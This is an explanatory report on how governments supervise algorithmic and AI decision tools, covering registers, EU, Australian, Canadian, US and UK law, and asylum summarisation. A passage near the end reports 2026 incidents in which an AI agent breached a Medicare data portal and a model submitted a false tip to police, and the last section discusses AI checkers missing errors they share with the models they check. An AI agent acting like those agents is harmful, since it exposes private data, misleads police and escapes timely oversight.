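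Some tools may be missing from the register. Only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear in it, though some of the others may use no AI. Chinook, the program that immigration lawyers have complained about for years, is not listed under that name. The immigration department may have listed it under another, or may not regard an Excel-based program as AI.

These omissions are common. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares registers and similar lists covering 72 countries. Only the American inventory includes a question on whether people can appeal, and only the American and Dutch ones include questions about risks. The American inventory covers 21 of the 23 topics in the comparison, but agencies filled in only 55% of the information on average.

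Agencies can also avoid scrutiny by reclassifying a tool. Das and colleagues traced 272 American systems that agencies had listed in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025 the agencies left 44 of these out of the new "high-impact" category, so they no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. They gave no explanation for 18 of the 28 that they moved straight to "not high-impact". Some of these changes may have been correct, but the agencies were judging their own tools. Two parts of the justice department disagreed about whether PATTERN, which estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, was high-impact.

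The 2025 inventory also dropped the question of whether a system can act without direct human involvement. Because each year's list replaces the last, information can disappear. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs disclosed that a score for patients' care needs used race, sex and age. A year later it left that answer blank. The researchers recommend that governments keep every version of an entry and give a reason for each reclassification.

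The Dutch register grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,421 in April 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). But 507 organisations had joined by then, so they had published fewer than three descriptions each on average. Most are under little or no obligation to register their tools. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called for registration to be compulsory for government organisations in *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025).

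Outsiders may learn little even from a completed entry. The entry for Avola stated that the municipality had carried out two impact assessments but did not give their findings. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* quotes one of the assessments, which its researchers obtained. It described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, an answer that an ombudsman or a claimant's lawyer cannot use.

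Registers have some value inside an agency, because filling in an entry makes staff review their tools. Attaching the full impact assessment and the latest error figures to each entry would be the most useful improvement for outsiders. Few claimants would read them, but ombudsmen, journalists and lawyers could use them on claimants' behalf.

### One new authority or stronger existing bodies?

People who think governments need more outside supervision disagree about who should provide it. One option is a single authority for algorithms, like the audit body that the Robodebt royal commission proposed for Australia. Such an authority could bring scarce specialists together. If ten inspectorates hire two data scientists each, none of them may be able to test a complex model, while a team of 20 could test several a year. A single authority could also recognise faults it had already seen elsewhere,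 and people would know where to complain.

The other option is to strengthen existing inspectorates, regulators and ombudsmen. They know the law and the daily work of their sector, which a team of data scientists would have to learn. They also already have legal powers, whereas a new authority could take years to set up. Existing bodies might pay less attention to algorithms if a new authority were responsible for them.

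A Dutch case from February 2026 supports this second option. DutchNews' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that justice ministry inspectors criticised the probation service for using error-ridden algorithms to assess the risk that prisoners and people awaiting trial would reoffend. The service uses one of them, OxRec, about 44,000 times a year to advise judges and prosecutors. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports that, in the inspectors' view, OxRec had never predicted the risk accurately. The inspectorate found this out without new authority. But it acted only once the tool was in heavy use, and it is part of the ministry responsible for probation.

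Nobody seems to have compared how many faults are found under each of the two arrangements. A mixture is probably best, with one team of technical experts testing tools for every supervisor while the existing bodies keep their legal powers. The Dutch system is partly like this, but a body that coordinates other supervisors does not necessarily have the staff to test models for them. A mixture also needs a rule about who acts when it is unclear which of two bodies is responsible for a tool, or each may leave it to the other.

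### When the supplier holds the knowledge

None of these supervisors can get information from an agency that does not have it. Das and colleagues found that, among the systems in the 2025 American inventory whose developer agencies had to report, outside contractors had built 37% and helped build another 26%. In Canada, outside suppliers developed 38% of the registered tools, and Das, Tessono and colleagues counted 46 tools that involved Microsoft.

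Suppose the heating agency rents its model from a company, which updates it in November. By Christmas the model is flagging twice as many people in shared houses. The agency asks why, and the company says its method is a trade secret. A regulator may have the power to demand every document the agency holds, but none of them explains the change.

Something similar could happen with Avola, which an outside company developed. The company may have tested it thoroughly, but the municipality did not track the system's errors and had no figures to show an ombudsman. It would have to rely on the company to find and admit any fault.

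An agency has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. It can then insist on error figures for each group of claimants, advance notice of every update, and a copy of the tool that regulators and independent researchers may test. A small town may not have enough bargaining power to get these terms from a large software company, so towns could buy together or use a standard contract from the national government.

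Supervisors can learn a lot from a test copy even if the code stays secret. They can enter the same invented claim twice, changing only the claimant's sex or address, and compare the scores, much as Lighthouse did with Rotterdam's model. They can also rerun old claims after each update to see whose results have changed. If a supplier will not allow even these tests, the agency should not use its product to decide who gets help.

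## What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act, the most detailed law on government decision tools, will not bind most agencies until 2 December 2027, and they may have until 2 August 2030 for tools they already use. Until then, people in the EU depend mainly on data protection law. Canada and the United States give their federal agencies binding instructions, which a later government can rewrite without passing a law. Australia still has no general law on automated decisions, three years after the Robodebt royal commission. Britain relaxed its rules on automated decisions in February 2026.

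### The EU's existing rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the loss of a benefit. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it and includes safeguards. Governments mostly rely on the last exception, since they can pass such a law themselves.

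In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a public agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign every decision. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after getting a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

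Suppose officials spend a minute on each claim that a fraud model flags, and refuse 97 of every 100. Under the court's reasoning, those decisions probably count as the model's. They probably would not if the officials read each file and refused only 40. But the SCHUFA case concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, so it is less clear how far the ruling covers an agency that calculates its own scores.

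The court also strengthened the right to an explanation in a February 2025 case about the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet. It held that a complex description of an algorithm is not enough, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. In a case like Ines's, a list of the model's weights would therefore not satisfy the rule, but telling the person that tax records appeared to show a second employer might be enough.

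Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when an official genuinely makes the decision, however much a faulty tool has influenced it. The AI Act will cover many of those cases.

### What the AI Act will add

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, and many tools for policing, asylum and border control. To count as AI, a system must infer how to produce its output. A formula that people wrote themselves, such as Robodebt's averaging, would probably fall outside the Act, though not outside the GDPR.

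The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its online edition of the Act, sets out the duty of human oversight. The maker must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reverse any result and stop the system. An EU government that banned overrides of such a system, as Australia did in aged care, would struggle to comply. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but national law can waive this rule for the police and border authorities, who are among the most likely users.

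Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, agencies must themselves assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), they must also monitor the system and, if it poses a risk, suspend it and inform those concerned. However, neither article requires an agency to test whether its reviewers catch errors.

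Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* specifies what the assessment must describe:

- how, for how long and how often the agency will use the system
- which groups it is likely to affect, and how it might harm them
- who will oversee it
- what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

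The agency must send the results to a national supervisor, but it does not need the supervisor's approval. It also does not have to consult the people affected. An agency could therefore predict a serious harm, describe a complaints procedure and go ahead, unless another law prohibited it.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. The research programme AlgoSoc notes that this right applies only where the GDPR doesn't already provide one. The right will therefore be mainly useful when an official makes the decision with the system's help.

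### A delay to 2027, and to 2030 for existing tools

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect less than a week earlier moved them to 2 December 2027 for tools of this kind. The delay covers the articles on human oversight, agencies' duties and rights assessments, according to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website.

The postponement does not cover Article 86, and the legal reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists 2 August 2026 as the date the right to an explanation takes effect. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An agency could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027. No court seems to have settled the point.

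The high-risk rules generally apply to systems in use before 2 December 2027 only once their design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, a deadline that was already in the original Act. The exemption covers a type of system, not just a single copy, so an agency can start using an older model after the 2027 cutoff and still benefit. Four invented cases show how this works.

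| Fraud model | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| A new design that a city introduces in January 2028 | Immediately |
| A model in use since 2025, with no significant change | 2 August 2030 |
| The same model, redesigned in March 2028 | March 2028 |
| An unchanged copy of the 2025 model that another city buys in 2029 | Probably 2 August 2030 |

Many agencies retrain their models every year or two, and it is unclear when retraining counts as a significant change. An agency might also delay a useful repair because the repair could make the legal duties apply sooner.

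#### Was the delay justified?

The amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), justifies the delay mainly by the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisors. Standards turn a general duty, such as being accurate enough, into tests a company can run. Without them, makers might pay for one set of tests and then have to start again. The lawyer Kowalski (2026) noted that even the Commission's guidance on which systems are high-risk was still a draft in August. The Council also argued in its press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (EEAS, 2026), that legal certainty would help European companies compete.

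This is a good argument for giving makers more time, but it is much weaker for public agencies, which need no technical standard to give their reviewers authority or to write down whom a tool may harm. Dutch public bodies have had a method for the second task since 2021. Lawmakers could have postponed the makers' duties and kept the agencies' simpler ones on schedule. Public authorities also gained their 16 extra months partly because their own governments were late. Governments had to name their supervisors by August 2025, but only eight countries had listed a contact point by March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*.

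The amendment also lets agencies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could help agencies in the EU that lack such data, as Britain's DWP did for all but one protected characteristic. But the amendment does not require anyone to test for bias. It also weakens the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to support that understanding. Bodies that protect fundamental rights must now request documents under the Act through the AI supervisor, though they can still demand them directly where other laws allow it.

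### Australia's unfinished reform

The Robodebt royal commission made two recommendations about automation, which the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) reproduces. Recommendation 17.1 was to consider a consistent legal framework, with clear routes to review, plain-language explanations and algorithms open to scrutiny by independent experts. Recommendation 17.2 was to consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated decisions.

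Because both recommendations used the word "consider", the Australian Government could accept them without promising a law. In November 2024 it asked the public for ideas about the framework. The Attorney-General's Department had by then found 46 provisions in existing legislation that let computers make decisions, the earliest from 2001. Some included safeguards, while others only gave permission. In 2026 the government was still promising, in its *AI Consumer safety priorities*, to develop the framework.

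The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts federal bills, explains that a computer can make a decision under legislation only if the law expressly authorises it. The bill must identify, by position, a person who is responsible for the result. Agencies should also seek advice before automating a decision that involves judgement, such as whether someone has made "reasonable efforts".

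iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that a government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, allows computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and forming a state of mind. A program could then judge, for example, whether a person's need for a piece of equipment is reasonable, as well as calculate what it costs. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that this would automate judgements about people's most basic rights and make those judgements harder to review. Authorising such automation before the general safeguards exist is risky, even though it might make judgements more consistent, as the government also argued in aged care.

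Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to create those safeguards. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes one standard for the whole government, with disclosure of where agencies use automation, human override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. The Medical Republic reports that it would implement both recommendations. Chaney cites a survey in which more than 80% of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, but they were constituents of hers who took part in a consultation, so they may not represent Australians in general. Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support. The separate Senate bill to restore overrides would cover only aged care.

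From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. The new duty does not require them to explain individual decisions.

Agencies have a poor record on disclosure so far. iTnews reports that the privacy regulator, the OAIC, checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. None published its policy on using automation. Some of the 23 may not have used their authority, but readers could not tell this from their websites.

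### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2020. Before a department uses a tool, it must complete a questionnaire on matters such as how serious the effects of a decision are and whether they are reversible. The resulting score, a percentage of the maximum points, determines which safeguards apply. A score of up to 25% puts the tool at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III and anything higher at Level IV.

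Outside experts must review tools from Level II upwards. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The department must also publish the questionnaire results, tell people that it uses automation, explain its decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

On other questions, the department earns points for precautions, such as consulting people and checking data. If it earns at least 80% of those points, the tool's score is reduced by 15%. Suppose a tool scores 55%, which is Level III. With enough precautions, its score falls to about 47%, which is Level II, where software may make the final decision alone. This is sensible if the precautions work, but the department answers the questions about its own tool.

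The directive covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as AI, so it would have applied to a scheme like Robodebt. It is already in force, unlike most of the AI Act's duties. But there seems to be no official count of tools that lack a required assessment. The immigration department did publish its assessment, but this did little to help visa applicants understand their cases.

### The American memorandum

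In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum rules for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system and assess its impact before using it. They must then monitor it, train the staff who run it, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet the rules, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

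The duty to stop is stricter than anything in Australia's current rules. But an agency can avoid all of these duties by deciding that its tool is not a *principal* basis for decisions. This matters because agencies left 44 systems out of the high-impact category in 2025.

The memorandum also does not bind state and local governments, so it would not have covered Michigan's fraud software or Allegheny County's child protection tool. Because it is not a law passed by Congress, the next president can replace it, as the Trump administration did with the Biden administration's version.

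### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The law firm Travers Smith explains in *UK's data protection reforms take effect* that an organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about the automation, lets them make their case, offers meaningful human intervention and lets them contest the result. Ministers can change these safeguards by regulation.

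Strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*. The change may therefore matter less for disability benefits than for housing support.

The rules apply only if no person is meaningfully involved in the decision. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the data protection regulator, the ICO, advises in draft guidance that a reviewer must have real authority, understand the output and be able to override it. Regulations that took effect in May 2026 also require the ICO to write a formal code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*.

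The looser rule makes harmless automation easier, such as approving a straightforward claim at once. But protection now comes mostly after the decision, and depends on people knowing their rights and having the energy to use them. A bill from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, the UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, would have required public authorities to complete an impact assessment of such tools beforehand. Data protection law already requires an assessment for risky uses of personal data, but that assessment focuses on the data rather than on every way a tool can go wrong.

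### How the rules compare

| | Before use | During use | After harm | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Assessment of risky data use | Limits on fully automated decisions | Complaint, court, compensation | Dutch tax authority failing on 10 of 12 points in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | Rights assessment | Trained overseers, monitoring, suspension | Explanation, complaint to a supervisor | Too early |
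| Australia | Legal authority for automated decisions | Disclosure in privacy policies from 10 December 2026 | Ordinary review and courts | 4 of 23 agencies disclosed automation |
| Canada | Scored questionnaire, expert review from Level II | A person decides at Levels III and IV | Reasons and a way to challenge | Published assessments, no count of missing ones |
| US federal agencies | Testing and impact assessment | Monitoring, human oversight, duty to stop | Appeal | Incomplete inventories, unexplained reclassification |
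| UK | Assessment of risky data use | Notice and human intervention on request | Right to contest, complaint, court | Little yet under the new rules |

There is little evidence of compliance anywhere, and most of it concerns paperwork. None of these rules clearly requires an agency to plant errors to test its reviewers, or to find and repay everyone a faulty tool has harmed, including those who never complained.

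An official signed the refusal of Ines's claim after reading only a language model's summary. What she could demand in response would depend heavily on where she lived. In Britain, she would have to show that the official's involvement was not meaningful before she could use the new safeguards. In an EU country, she could make a similar argument under the GDPR, and from December 2027 she might also get an explanation under the AI Act, unless the agency's model was old enough to be exempt until 2030. Under Canada's directive, she would get reasons whether or not an official was involved, but only if a federal department handled her claim. In the United States, her claim would probably go to a state or local office, which the federal memorandum does not cover.

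## Can governments supervise language models and AI agents?

Governments can supervise language models, but the usual tests for risk scores don't work on them. Britain's Home Office has checked very little of what its models write about asylum seekers. AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as writing text, are even harder to supervise because researchers have hardly tested them on government work.

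A fraud model gives every claim a number, which an agency can later compare with what officials found. A language model might turn a long interview into a two-page summary with forty statements, any of which could be false or misleading. The summary could also leave out something important, so the agency has to define what an error is before it can measure how often errors occur. The text also depends on the *prompt*, the written instructions given to the model, and the same prompt can produce different text each time. If the supplier changes the model, the agency's old test results may no longer apply.

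Agencies also keep adding tools. The APS AI Tracker page *Department of Social Services*, which uses a language model to summarise changes to the Australian department's public statement on AI, lists three substantial revisions between February and September 2026. The department promises that a person checks every AI output before anyone acts on it, but it has not finished its internal register of uses. One of its newest tools converts handwritten compensation applications into text, which staff must compare with the original before making any decision. That rule is sound for copies, which should match the original word for word, but checking a summary takes judgement because summaries are meant to leave things out.

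### Britain's two asylum tools

The Home Office uses one language-model tool to answer officials' questions about the countries people have fled, based on the department's own policy notes, and another to summarise asylum interviews. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), it fully introduced the first in July 2025 and the second in April 2026.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small trials in which officials with and without each tool logged how long their cases took.

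| | Policy search | Interview summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved per case | 37 minutes | 23 minutes (32%) |
| Accuracy in the trial | Users found 82% of answers sufficient | Specialists rejected 9% of summaries |
| Users who lacked confidence | 5% not confident | 23% not fully confident |
| Checks since full introduction | Specialist testing, no published figures | 45 of 203 summaries failed |

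The search tool's trial went fairly well. It saved more time, and officials still had to open the full policy note before deciding, so they had a chance to notice a bad answer. But the 82% figure measures user satisfaction. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the digital rights group commissioned, objects that the Home Office never measured the tool's accuracy directly. An official who didn't know that a country had just changed its laws could be satisfied with an answer that omitted the change.

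Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that specialists had checked 203 summaries since April. They passed 139 and failed 45, or 22%. The other 19 are unexplained. Of 56 summaries that went to a second review, 30 failed again. Even if only those 30 were faulty, the failure rate would be about 15%, compared with 9% in the trial. The increase is uncertain, because the specialists may have applied a different standard and it is unclear how they chose the sample.

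The trial found no sign that the summaries made decisions worse, but specialists had read every summary and removed the faulty ones before caseworkers saw them. Since April, specialists have checked about three in every thousand, according to Illingworth's estimate, which is based on an average of 17,515 cases a month. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* gives the same proportion. Caseworkers therefore now receive faulty summaries that specialists would have removed during the trial.

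The tool would still save time with more checking. If it saves 23 minutes on each of 17,500 cases a month, it saves about 6,700 hours. Comparing 5% of the summaries with their transcripts, at an hour each, would take 875 hours.

Social workers in England use language models in a similar way, to transcribe and write up their conversations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 of them from 17 councils, and almost all reported benefits, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. Parker (2026), who works at the institute, writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools could give social workers much more time with the people in their care. But the councils mostly evaluated efficiency and had not looked closely at the effects on those people. Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*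 that views varied widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking them.

These effects can be hard to see in a single case. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes. A social worker reading one woman's summary would probably not notice the bias. A council could find it by changing only the person's sex in the notes and comparing the summaries, the kind of test that Lighthouse ran on Rotterdam's model.

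### How an omission can escape every check

Suppose an asylum seeker, Karim, says on page 4 of his interview transcript that police arrested him at a protest and released him the next day. On page 27, while answering a question about his mother, he says officers came to her house last month with a warrant for him. The language model's summary includes the arrest and release but omits the warrant. This mistake is plausible because, according to research cited in the legal opinion, language models can neglect the middle of a long text. The caseworker concludes that the police have lost interest in Karim and refuses his claim.

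The Home Office's specialists would probably never see this summary, and if they did, they might well pass it. Illingworth explains that a summary fails only if it is factually inconsistent or useless for getting to know the case. The specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score on that cannot fail it. In the trial, however, they rejected summaries with missing information.

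The caseworker has the best chance of catching the omission, because Norris, then the responsible minister, told parliament that officials must read all the evidence. But Alsherif and Deen point out that officials don't have to check the summary against the transcript, and someone who already thinks they know the story may skim page 27. The designers left page references out of the summary to keep the trial simple. References would help an official check what the summary includes but not find what it omits.

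Open Rights Group's lawyers suspect that officials rely on the summaries, because reading the whole transcript carefully would cancel out the time saved. The trial figures don't fully support this. Officials saved 23 minutes, or 32%, per transcript, which implies that their time fell from about 72 minutes to 49, so they were still reading a good deal. Some said the summary helped them refresh their memory of a case. However, officials logged their own times during a trial, and they may read less when the tool is routine and the backlog is long.

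Karim could correct the mistake at once, but he doesn't know about it. Applicants can correct their interview record, but the Home Office doesn't show them the summary or tell them that it used AI. The monthly quality check covers whether the caseworker considered all the evidence, but not the summary itself. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months, but this caseworker doesn't know that this one is wrong.

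On appeal, Karim's lawyer may find page 27 and win. The tribunal would conclude that the official had overlooked the page, because the refusal doesn't mention the summary. The Home Office would correct this one decision without learning that its tool had contributed to the error.

The Home Office can therefore truthfully say that AI makes no asylum decisions, even when a summary has changed the result. Norris said the tools give officials information that "further informs outcomes", and an agency should record that influence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes an auditable chain that links the source data to the model's output, the decision and its effects. In Karim's case, the Home Office would have to keep the summary, the prompt and the model version with his file. After his appeal, it could search for other summaries that had left out a warrant.

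The Home Office should also show applicants the summary before it decides, since they know best what is missing. According to the legal opinion, fairness already requires this, though a court might disagree. Applicants would need time, and often a translator and a lawyer, to check it, so the summaries would save less time.

Outside supervision has been slow. Neither of the Home Office's OpenAI-based asylum tools is on Britain's algorithm register, and the Home Office says it is completing the records retrospectively. The independent inspector of borders and immigration is considering an investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspector had already found in 2025 that one of the tools varied in effectiveness and reliability. The Home Office has promised to publish new evaluations.

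### Agents that act on their own

An agent could read a letter about a change of address, update the claimant's record, recalculate the benefit and send a demand for repayment. When a language model only writes a summary, an official still has to make the decision, but an agent can complete all these steps before anybody checks them. Small error rates also add up. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time gets the whole task right only about 82% of the time.

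Australia's Department of Social Services began disclosing pilots of tools for building agents in July 2026. An agency that wants to know whether an agent is good enough would normally look for a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks with a way of scoring the results. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, drew on research into public administration to work out what a useful benchmark for government must do:

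- test a whole process, in which later steps depend on earlier ones
- use realistic tasks and data
- cover work that public bodies do, or work with the same legal demands
- report what the agent costs to run
- report whether it treats different groups fairly

An analysis of more than 1,300 papers found no benchmark that met all of its five criteria. Only eight benchmarks tested a whole process relevant to the public sector, in fields such as court administration, logistics and climate finance. None covered benefits or visas. About 21% of the papers reported costs, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one reported both.

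A language model did most of the classifying, and the researchers labelled 54 papers themselves to check it. The model classed fewer benchmarks as relevant to the public sector than they did (15% of papers against 24%), so the true number may be higher than eight. But its labels for cost and fairness closely matched theirs, and if only one paper reports both, at most one could meet all the criteria, so the main finding is probably right. An agency could still test an agent on its own old cases, which would be more informative than a general benchmark, but each agency would have to build that test itself.

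Two incidents in 2026 suggest that an agent's mistakes can also go unreported for months, although these agents belonged to AI companies, not governments. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

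If an AI agent handling benefits sent 100 wrong repayment demands a day, a two-month delay in catching the error would result in about 6,000 of them. An agency therefore has to restrict what an agent can do as well as review its work afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this *action control*, meaning limits on an agent's tools and actions that apply as it acts. For example, the software could let the agent update an address but block every repayment demand until an official approved it.

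### Could AI check AI?

Since officials can't read everything these tools produce, an agency could have another model check the output. That model could compare all 17,500 of a month's asylum summaries with their transcripts, whereas the Home Office's specialists checked 203 in about four months. The model would not get tired, and the agency could give it the same instructions for every case.

The benchmark study shows both the promise and the limits of this idea. Its researchers compared the model's labels with their own, on a scale where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect. The model scored 100% on whether a paper reported costs, but only 29% on whether a benchmark tested a whole process. The second question was hard, since the researchers scored only 63% with each other. But the model also applied a looser standard than they did, saying yes about three times as often,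 and a checker with the wrong standard can repeat the same mistake across every case.

The checker may also share the faults of the model it checks. Suppose 1,750 of the 17,500 summaries (10%) leave out something important. A checker that catches 80% of these would miss 350. If both models neglect the middle of long transcripts, the checker might catch only 40% and miss 1,050. This is a realistic worry because Kim and colleagues found shared mistakes among language models.

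The agency should test the checker on omissions that people have found in real summaries. Testing it on good summaries with facts deleted at random would make it look better than it is, because the most dangerous omissions are the ones that both models tend to make.

A checking model can't take responsibility for a refusal either. If it approved Karim's summary, the caseworker could blame the checker, the manager could blame the caseworker, and the supplier could point out that officials make the decisions. The agency would do better to use the checker to show officials what to look at. A note that page 27 mentions a warrant missing from the summary takes a minute to verify, and the official who reads the page still answers for the decision. People would also have to read a random sample of the summaries the checker passed, to find errors both models missed.
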